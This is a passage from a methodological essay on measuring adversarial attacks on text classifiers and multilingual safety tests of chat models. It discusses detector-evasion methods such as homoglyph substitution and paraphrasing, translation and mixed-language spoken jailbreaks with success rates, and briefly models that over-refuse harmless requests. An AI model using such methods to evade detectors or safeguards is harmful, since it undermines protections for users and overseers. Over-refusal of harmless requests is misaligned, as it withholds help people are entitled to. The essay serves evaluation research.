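Roth and colleagues chose every threshold in the VSR by judgement. Their paraphraser's outputs had similarity scores of around 0.65 before they trained it to attack, so they set the similarity limit at 0.6 to allow slightly lower scores. For the language threshold, they say only that they set 0.5 empirically.

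The similarity limit happens to suit their own attack. In the published samples, the generator's outputs score between 0.71 and 0.82, while those of mBAE and mCLARE, which change only a word or so, score between 0.92 and 0.99. A limit of 0.85 would reject all three of the generator's samples and none of the others. A stricter limit wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since a good paraphrase changes many words, but the choice of limit could decide which attack scores best.

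The same threshold can also be stricter for some languages than for others. mBAE and mCLARE did worse on German, which Roth and colleagues partly attribute to the shorter German texts in their test sets. Replacing one word lowers the fluency score more in a short text than in a long one. Lingua's confidence also depends on text length and language, so the language threshold has the same problem.

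For fluency, the researchers plotted results under both standards, so readers can see how much the choice matters. They didn't do the same for language, and the curves don't show how many outputs failed each check. In the invented example, suppose 40 of the 90 rejected outputs had a confidence between 0.3 and 0.5, and 50 of the 430 accepted ones had a confidence between 0.5 and 0.7. The success rate would then be 47% with a threshold of 0.3, 43% with 0.5 and 38% with 0.7. The researchers could publish all three with almost no extra work.

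Varying the threshold still doesn't correct the detector's errors, but people who can read the outputs can estimate them. Let T be the number of the 520 outputs that really are in the original language. If the detector accepts a share a of those and a share b of the rest, then

(outputs accepted) = a · T + b · (520 − T)

Suppose people check a sample and find that a is 0.95 and b is 0.10. With 430 outputs accepted, T is about 445, so the corrected success rate is 44.5% instead of 43%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel here but won't always. The sample has to include rejected outputs as well as accepted ones, to reveal good texts that the detector threw out. It also has to come from the attack being scored, since an attack may find texts that the detector handles unusually badly.

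### Counting the text and reporting the change

Another approach is to report changes of language alongside the success rate, without adjusting the rate itself. Macko, Moro and colleagues (2024) did this in *Authorship Obfuscation in Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detection*, for attacks that disguise machine-written text as human writing. The victim models are classifiers meant to tell the two apart, and an attack succeeds when a classifier no longer detects a machine-written text that it detected before the attack.

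The researchers tested 10 disguising methods against 37 classifiers in 11 languages, for a total of 4,070 combinations. The texts came from an existing collection of news articles, about 8,000 written by people and 66,000 by eight language models. Some methods translated a text into another language and back, some paraphrased it, and some edited words or characters. Several were designed only for English, but the researchers also ran them on the other languages to see whether an attacker could use them there.

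To check what the methods had done to the texts, they calculated several measures of similarity and one of language, which they call LangCheck. It is the percentage of texts whose language had changed according to a fastText language detector. Three of the researchers also rated a sample by hand, from −1 (unusable) through 0 (damaged but readable) to 1 (no obvious damage). These are the results for seven of the ten methods:

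| Method | LangCheck | Average success | Rating, English | Rating, German | Rating, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER (English-only paraphraser) | 51.79% | 20% | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Pegasus (English-only paraphraser) | 28.17% | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| ChatGPT, asked to paraphrase in the text's language | 1.38% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Translation and back with NLLB-200 | 0.30% | 21% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
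| GPTZeroBypasser (Cyrillic lookalikes) | 37.33% | 44% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| HomoglyphAttack (lookalikes from many scripts) | 2.74% | 57% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ALISON (small edits) | 2.77% | 3% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The success rates are averages over the 11 languages. They cover only classifiers that did well on the original texts and only texts from the three best language models, whereas LangCheck covers all the texts.

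DIPPER and Pegasus probably turned many texts into English or inserted English passages. In one example, DIPPER received a Spanish news item about two French soldiers in a hospital in Albacete and produced an English sentence about a visit by the Italian minister of defence. Someone who wants to publish a disguised article in Spanish can't use that output, even if every classifier labels it as human-written.

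The third high figure, for GPTZeroBypasser, has a different cause. This method replaces nine Latin letters with Cyrillic lookalikes and inserts invisible characters, so the words stay the same to a reader. Macko and colleagues assume that the Cyrillic letters confused the language detector. HomoglyphAttack also inserts lookalikes but draws them from many scripts, so no single wrong language gets most of the evidence, and its LangCheck is only 2.74%. The assumption about Cyrillic letters is plausible, and a breakdown by language could test it. If it is right, GPTZeroBypasser's figure should be high for languages in Latin letters and close to zero for Arabic, where the method has few letters to replace.

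The detector flagged GPTZeroBypasser's texts often and HomoglyphAttack's rarely, but human raters saw less damage in GPTZeroBypasser's texts. A rule that rejected every text with a changed language label would remove more than a third of GPTZeroBypasser's outputs and almost none of HomoglyphAttack's.

Even the low LangCheck figures probably include texts that were in the wrong language before the attack. ALISON changes about 1% of the characters, so it is unlikely to have changed the language of 2.77% of the texts. Four of the editing methods, including ALISON, have nearly identical figures, between 2.74% and 2.78%. The same detector found a mismatch with the intended language in 14.29% of the texts by LLaMA 65B and in none of those by GPT-4. The average for the eight models is about 3.3%, and adding the human-written articles would lower it to around 3%, close to the figures for the four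 methods. LangCheck therefore seems to compare each output with the language the text was supposed to be in, not the language it was in before the attack. This would also explain why translating a text into another language and back gives a figure below 1%, since the second translation has a fixed target language and so repairs some of the mismatches.

When a paper reports the two rates separately, readers who accept a change of language still get the full success rate, but other readers can't find the rate of successes in the original language by subtraction. Suppose Pegasus succeeded on 34% of texts and changed the language of 28%, ignoring that the two rates cover different texts. If every text that changed language also fooled the classifier, only 6% of texts were successes in the original language. If none did, the figure is 34%. For DIPPER, the range is 0% to 20%. To narrow these ranges,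 researchers have to publish how many texts both changed language and fooled the classifier.

Macko and colleagues argue that changing the language can't be the only reason for Pegasus's success, because DIPPER changed the language almost twice as often and succeeded much less. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often Pegasus fooled a classifier while keeping the text in its original language.

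The researchers used human ratings and similarity measures, rather than LangCheck alone, to decide which methods to keep in their later experiments. They excluded DIPPER and Pegasus but kept GPTZeroBypasser, although an automatic rule based only on language would have penalized GPTZeroBypasser more than Pegasus. The human ratings covered 10 texts for each method in each language, 1,100 in all, and all three raters agreed on 65% of them.

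The check was coarse, though. Macko and colleagues say a large human study would have needed proficient annotators in 11 languages, so the ratings are better evidence of obvious damage than of preserved meaning. The ratings also aren't fully consistent. Text in mixed languages should get a 0 on the scale, but a published Pegasus output that begins "The hospital Universitario de Albacete" and continues in Spanish received a 1.

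### Asking people

For many languages, the automatic checks don't exist. Lent (2025), in *Beyond Weaponization*, extended TextFooler, the attack that replaces words with synonyms, to up to 70 languages, 29 of which have few digital resources. This meant removing most of the original's quality control:

| Step in TextFooler | Change for 70 languages |
|---|---|
| Skip very common words | Dropped, because most languages have no list of them |
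| Find synonyms with English word vectors built for the purpose | General-purpose fastText word vectors, with the similarity limit lowered from 0.7 to 0.6 |
| Require the same part of speech | Dropped, because only 45 of the 70 languages had a readily available tool |
| Keep the successful sentence closest to the original | Dropped, so the attack keeps the first sentence that flips the label |

Lent does not describe a language check either. The word vectors are specific to each language, so most replacements should be in the right language, but nothing guarantees it.

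The victim models classified short texts by topic. On a set of news, travel and children's articles, the attack flipped 26% of XLM-R large's correct labels in high-resource languages, 34% in medium-resource languages and 39% in low-resource languages. These percentages include every flip, regardless of the quality of the sentence.

To find out how many were valid, Lent asked a native or highly proficient speaker of each of eight languages, including Bengali, Danish and Haitian Creole, to assess ten pairs of original and changed sentences. They judged that 75 of the 80 changed sentences (93.75%) were still true to the original topic, but that only 36.25% were both fluent and grammatical. Another 31.25% were awkward, 16.25% were ungrammatical, and 16.25% were both. About a third of the changes were neither synonyms nor typing errors, including wrong inflections and antonyms.

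The attack's success rate therefore depends heavily on which criterion is used. If the 80 pairs are typical, the 34% success rate for medium-resource languages falls to about 32% when the sentence must keep its topic, and to about 12% when it must also be fluent and grammatical.

The 93.75% is probably too high. The speakers saw the original sentence and its correct topic, and Lent asked them whether the change could lead a reasonable classifier to another topic, not which topic they would choose themselves. A topic is also hard to change by replacing a few words. An antonym can reverse the opinion in a film review, but an article about travel will still be about travel. Ten pairs per language are also too few to show much about any one language. If a quarter of the sentences in a language were invalid, ten random pairs would still all be valid about 6% of the time.

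Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided several of these problems in their survey of 378 people, though they used only English reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first judged a mix of five altered and five unaltered reviews without knowing which were which. They labeled each review before learning the correct label, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later questions showed them other altered reviews next to the originals.

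Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered reviews, with rates ranging from 46.5% to 68.5% depending on the attack. They also suspected 21.43% of the unaltered reviews, so an attack only has to bring suspicion down to that level, not to zero. In the reviews they suspected, they correctly identified 45% of the changed words, or 52% when the researchers told them how many to look for.

The survey also shows that an automatic check can differ widely from human judgement. Participants said that 40.6% of the altered reviews contained grammar errors that weren't in the original, while LanguageTool, a widely used grammar checker, found errors in only 17.7%.

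Human answers can also mislead if the question is unclear. Dyrmishi and colleagues report, with surprise, that people noticed more grammar errors in texts they took for human writing. But their questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. People suspected that 44.6% of the texts with the answer "yes" were not human writing, compared with 73.0% of those with "no". Bad grammar therefore made people more suspicious, as one would expect. The results for individual attacks also suggest that the answers were reversed. CLARE ranked worst on this question and best on a later one about added errors, while BERT-Attack ranked best on this question and worst on the later one. The researchers probably coded the answers to the first question backwards.

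Neither study asked whether the text had stayed in its original language. Lent's speakers could choose between a typing error, a synonym, both or "other", so a foreign word would have been counted as "other". A study of language consistency has to ask readers which languages they see, whether they understand the text and whether they would expect it in that setting.

An evaluation also has to choose readers who match the attacker's audience. Even with English texts, people with professional proficiency were more suspicious (64.6%) than native or bilingual speakers (54.8%) and people with limited proficiency (57.0%).

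### What a paper has to report

Two success rates are comparable only if they have the same denominator. Lent attacked only texts that each victim model had labelled correctly, an average of 134 per model and language. This is sensible because a text the model already gets wrong needs no attack, but it means each model faced a different set of texts. If a model labels 1,000 of 1,250 texts correctly and 430 attacks succeed, the success rate is 43% of the texts attacked but 34% of all texts.

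The attack's settings matter just as much. When Macko and colleagues lowered the share of characters that HomoglyphAttack replaces from 10% to 1%, its success on Spanish texts against one classifier fell from 97% to 19%. The cut-off score a classifier uses to identify machine-written text also matters. When the researchers set the cut-offs using only a tenth of the original test texts, DIPPER's average success fell from 20% to 13%.

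Dyrmishi and colleagues ask researchers to specify which systems and assumptions their study targets and to justify their criteria accordingly. None of the nine attacks in their survey was best on every criterion, so a paper that picks its criteria after seeing the results can make a mediocre attack look good. For an attack that might change the language, a complete report would contain at least the following. The right-hand column continues the invented example:

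| What to report | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Who has to read the text | Customers who know only English |
| Which inputs were attacked | 1,000 reviews that the victim model labelled correctly, out of 1,250 |
| Limits on the attack | Any rewording, at most 100 queries per review |
| Label flips | 600 |
| Label flips in another language | 140, of which 90 passed all the other checks |
| Success without and with the language check | 52% and 43% |
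| Language detector and its settings | Lingua with five languages loaded, threshold 0.5 |
| Success at other language thresholds | 47% at 0.3, 38% at 0.7 |
| The detector's result on the unchanged inputs | 12 of the 1,000 fail |
| Human check | 200 label flips, accepted and rejected, with three readers for each and the exact questions |

It is easy to overlook the detector's results on the unchanged inputs. If it already rejects some of the original texts, as it apparently did in the collection that Macko and colleagues used, those rejections shouldn't be attributed to the attack.

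Researchers should also publish the changed texts, where it is safe, with the scores for each one. Someone whose users read both English and Hindi can then drop the language check and recalculate the success rate for their own system. Dyrmishi and colleagues released their altered reviews with the participants' answers, and Macko and colleagues offer about 740,000 disguised texts to other researchers on request.

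## How do safety tests of chat models treat a change of language?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with tax fraud. To test this, researchers send a model many such requests and count how often it answers them. A translated or mixed-language request usually counts as valid in these tests if it keeps its intent, because someone misusing a chat model has no original text to stay close to, and help with tax fraud does the same harm whether they ask for it in English or in Hindi. According to *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a test of refusals in Somali, Yong and colleagues showed in the early days of GPT-4 that translations into low-resource languages could get past the model's safeguards.

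Researchers who drop the language-consistency constraint have to check instead that the translation kept the meaning, that the model interpreted the request correctly, and that whoever judges the reply can read it.

### Is it still the same request?

In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated over 6,000 prompts by machine and by hand, and native speakers checked the results. Machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin, so a native speaker had to edit the output heavily. Other translations kept English names, which accidentally created mixed-language requests. Testers therefore still need to check the language of each request, but they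 should compare it with the intended language instead of the original one.

An accurate translation can also lose the harmful intent. One prompt concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute assessed the Cantonese replies by Canadian law. The copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so by that standard the model had no reason to refuse.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) relied on automatic checks of their translations. They gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages, each with a link to a web page, and recorded whether the model opened the page and, if it did, whether its reply was harmful. Two other models checked the translated requests and accepted 86.5% to 100% of them, depending on the language and the checker. The ten models opened the page 27.5 percentage points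 more often for requests in Igbo than in English. The gap was still 23.3 points with only the translations that passed the strictest check, so bad translation probably explains little of it. But no native speaker checked these requests, and an automatic checker may miss phrasing that sounds odd to an Igbo speaker.

### Refused or not understood?

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't deliberately refuse it, but its useless reply may still count as safe. Take an invented example of 100 harmful requests in some language. The model fails to understand 40 and writes something irrelevant, refuses 30 and answers 30. Its failure rate depends on the scoring rule:

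| What counts as a failure | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful answer, out of all requests | 30/100 | 30% |
| A harmful answer, out of the requests understood | 30/60 | 50% |
| Anything except a refusal, out of all requests | 70/100 | 70% |

Suppose the same model understands all 100 requests in English, refuses 60 and answers 40. All three rules then give 40% for English. The same set of replies in the other language therefore looks safer than the English replies under the first rule and less safe under the other two.

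The 30% is the right figure for how often the model gives harmful help today. The 50% is a better measure of how well its refusal training carries over to the language, and a better guide to what might happen if a later version understands more. But it isn't a forecast, because the requests the model understood may be simpler or more obviously harmful than the rest.

The third rule resembles one that the institutes used in a later test of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the pass rate as the number of passes divided by the total number of tasks. An agent passes a malicious task only by refusing it outright. Annotators mark a reply "NA" when a technical failure prevents them from assessing its safety, and under the printed formula such a reply lowers the pass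 rate. Confusion therefore makes an agent look less safe in this test, but it makes a chat model look safer in a test that counts only harmful answers.

To measure comprehension directly, Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarise the goal of each request in English. The four smallest, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, recovered 99.2% of the goals of English requests. In Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, they recovered between 10.0% and 48.4%. The share of harmful replies, among requests for which the model opened the page, changed in opposite directions for small models and for four commercial ones:

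| Models | Harmful replies, English | Harmful replies, four lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Four commercial models | 46.5% | 60.7% |

The small models' harmless replies to Igbo requests were mostly failures to produce a usable answer, not signs that the models had become better at refusing. An automated audit classed 71.1% of these replies as failures and 27.3% as refusals. For the commercial models, the figures were 27.8% and 65.6%. Nobody checked the audit's labels by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

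Nawal and colleagues also split the small models' results by comprehension, leaving out requests about copyright. When a model understood the translated request, harmful replies were about as common as in English (71.0% against 67.9%). When it didn't, they were less common than in English (53.7% against 63.8%). The rate probably stayed above half because a model can repeat harmful material from the English web page even when it can't state what the user wanted. The invented example therefore oversimplifies tests with web pages or tools, where a model can misunderstand a request and still answer it harmfully.

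Two studies of African languages recommend reporting comprehension alongside safety. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate fell by 46 percentage points from English to Yoruba, and that low measured harm in Yoruba often reflected poor comprehension. *TukaBench* (2026) counts off-target or incoherent replies as a separate category, "deflections". Harmless requests also produced more deflections in African languages than in English, which is good evidence that many deflections come from poor comprehension rather than caution.

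### Safety and comprehension in mixed speech

Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, examined both comprehension and safety for spoken requests that mix languages. They translated JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful English requests and 100 similar harmless ones, into French, German, Italian and Spanish. GPT-4o then wrote versions in all ten pairs of the five languages, with roughly half the words from each language in the pair. In pairs with English, the grammar came from the other language. A speech synthesiser read the requests aloud, and native speakers checked both the texts and the recordings.

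They played the recordings to nine models that accept speech. GPT-4.1 sorted the replies into refusals, deflections and "jailbroken" replies, which complied at least partly. The last column below shows how many spoken school maths problems each model solved, averaged over the five languages. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Jailbroken, one language | Jailbroken, two languages other than English | Deflected, same mixtures | Maths problems solved |
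|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small | 46.8 | 49.8 | 12.3 | 72.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 24.2 | 33.0 | 9.0 | 14.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 16.8 | 4.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8 | 15.7 | 12.5 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6 | 14.2 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2 | 12.3 | 7.3 | 74.1 |
| SALMoNN | 24.8 | 10.7 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7 | 7.9 | 1.5 | 97.9 |
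| Average | 16.4 | 20.9 | 9.3 | 45.0 |

Mixing two languages other than English raised the jailbreak rate for eight of the nine models. Leaving out deflections makes the average increase slightly larger, with the rate rising from about 17% to 23%. It makes a big difference for Audio Flamingo 3, which often deflected. That model's rate rises from 26% to 38% when deflections are left out, compared with 24% to 28% in the table.

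Adding English to another language had a much smaller effect. The average jailbreak rate was 17.0%, only 0.6 points higher than for one language, and the rate fell for three models. Ceccatelli and colleagues describe a consistent ordering in which every kind of mixing is worse than one language, but the evidence for mixtures with English is weak. The larger effect of mixtures without English may also come partly from the absence of English, because the one-language average includes English, which usually had the lowest jailbreak rate. Comparing a French–German mixture with French alone and German alone would separate the effect of mixing from the effect of leaving out English.

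The models understood language mixtures less well, but that does not fully explain how they responded. The researchers built harmless requests in the same way as the harmful ones. Going from one language to two languages other than English lowered the share of harmless requests that the models helped with from 70.9% to 55.7%, and raised deflections from 4.6% to 16.7%. If poorer comprehension were the whole explanation, harmful answers should also have become rarer, but they became more common. Voxtral helped with 68.5% of these harmless mixtures and 49.8% of the harmful ones, so it understood many harmful requests and answered them anyway.

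Voxtral did well on the maths problems but had the highest jailbreak rate, which also counts against poor comprehension as the main cause. This is weaker evidence than the results on harmless mixtures, because each maths problem was in a single language.

A high refusal rate can be misleading, as with SALMoNN, the exception. It refused 84.3% of the harmful mixtures without English, more than most of the other models, but it also refused 61.8% of harmless requests in a single language and solved almost none of the maths problems. The scoring followed JailbreakBench's rule of counting an empty reply as a refusal, so some apparent refusals by any of these models may have been failures to process the recording.

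A model that refuses everything can also score well on a test with only harmful requests. When Ceccatelli and colleagues instructed the models to confirm what a request meant before answering, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 86.6% to 88.2% for harmful requests and from 10.8% to 89.3% for harmless ones.

### Can the judge read the reply?

Most of these tests use another language model to judge the replies, because people can't read thousands of them in every language. Ceccatelli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with those of two people, both native speakers of English, German and Italian, on 180 replies. GPT-4.1's labels matched the people's 85.0% of the time, almost as often as the two people's labels matched each other (86.7%). On German–Italian mixtures, these figures fell to 76.7% and 84.4%.

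Most disagreements were about whether a reply was a deflection or a partial answer. Only 0.6% of all comparisons between judge and human involved confusing a refusal with a jailbroken reply. The refusal rates are therefore more reliable than the split between the other two categories, at least for the languages the annotators knew.

The institutes found larger problems in their test of chat models, where the judge's labels differed from human labels on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones. The judge's most common error was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Farsi, where refusals often begin with an explanation, it also missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the reply. Vij and colleagues used the human labels for their published rates, so these errors didn't affect the main results.

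In the test of agents, one judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. One of the two judges officially supported only English. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that the institutes leading the exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools, so other participants depended on tools that worked worst for some of their own languages.

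Human checks are often missing for these languages. Nawal and colleagues had native speakers check the judge in English, Chinese and Hindi, where exact agreement was 85%, 81% and 78%. For Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, they had to rely on machine translation and other automatic judges, which may share the first judge's mistakes.

Safety tests also need to score the language of the reply separately, because a refusal in the wrong language still withholds the harmful help, though the user may not understand the explanation. One of the chat models answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. In the agent test, one model's output matched the language of the task 99% to 100% of the time, while the other's match rate fell to about 50% for Telugu. Seah and colleagues report this language consistency separately from safety.

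### Do the models differ, or the scoring?

Published results differ on how much protection is lost outside English. Vij and colleagues found that both chat models stayed within about 10% to 15% of their English results in every language. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% for one and 14% for the other. In the agent tests, one model did best in English, but the other did not. The chat exercise took place in February 2025, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), so newer models may behave differently.

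According to the *Claude 4 1 System Card*, Anthropic ran an abridged set of single-reply safety tests on Claude Opus 4.1, only in English. For the later Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 8*, an outside summary of that model's system card, gives a harmless response rate of 97.84%, with minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that output quality varies by language. It also reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

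The minimal differences in those seven languages don't contradict the large drop for Yoruba, because the models, requests and languages all differ. None of the seven is an African language with as little training data as Yoruba or Igbo, and a model that handles Russian well may still do badly in Igbo.

Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. The small models that Nawal and colleagues tested seem safer in lower-resource languages mainly because unusable replies count as harmless. For the commercial models, the disagreement more likely comes from the models themselves. Nawal and colleagues also had the models answer the same English requests in English and in another language. Harmful replies rose from 50.3% in English to 57.4% in the other language according to one judge, and from 48.7% to 54.1% according to another. Vij and colleagues likewise found that when English and non-English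 replies got different verdicts, over 80% of the cases were attributable to real differences in content.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes such failures to models not refusing requests that they internally register as harmful. The tested models often answered both harmful and harmless requests in lower-resource languages, so they could still follow instructions. The researchers could also identify harmful requests from a model's internal activity, even in languages where it rarely refused. Strengthening a signal taken from high-resource languages restored refusals in one model, Qwen2.5-7B. A model like this needs training that connects its detection of harm to refusal. Improving only its comprehension could make harmful answers more common.
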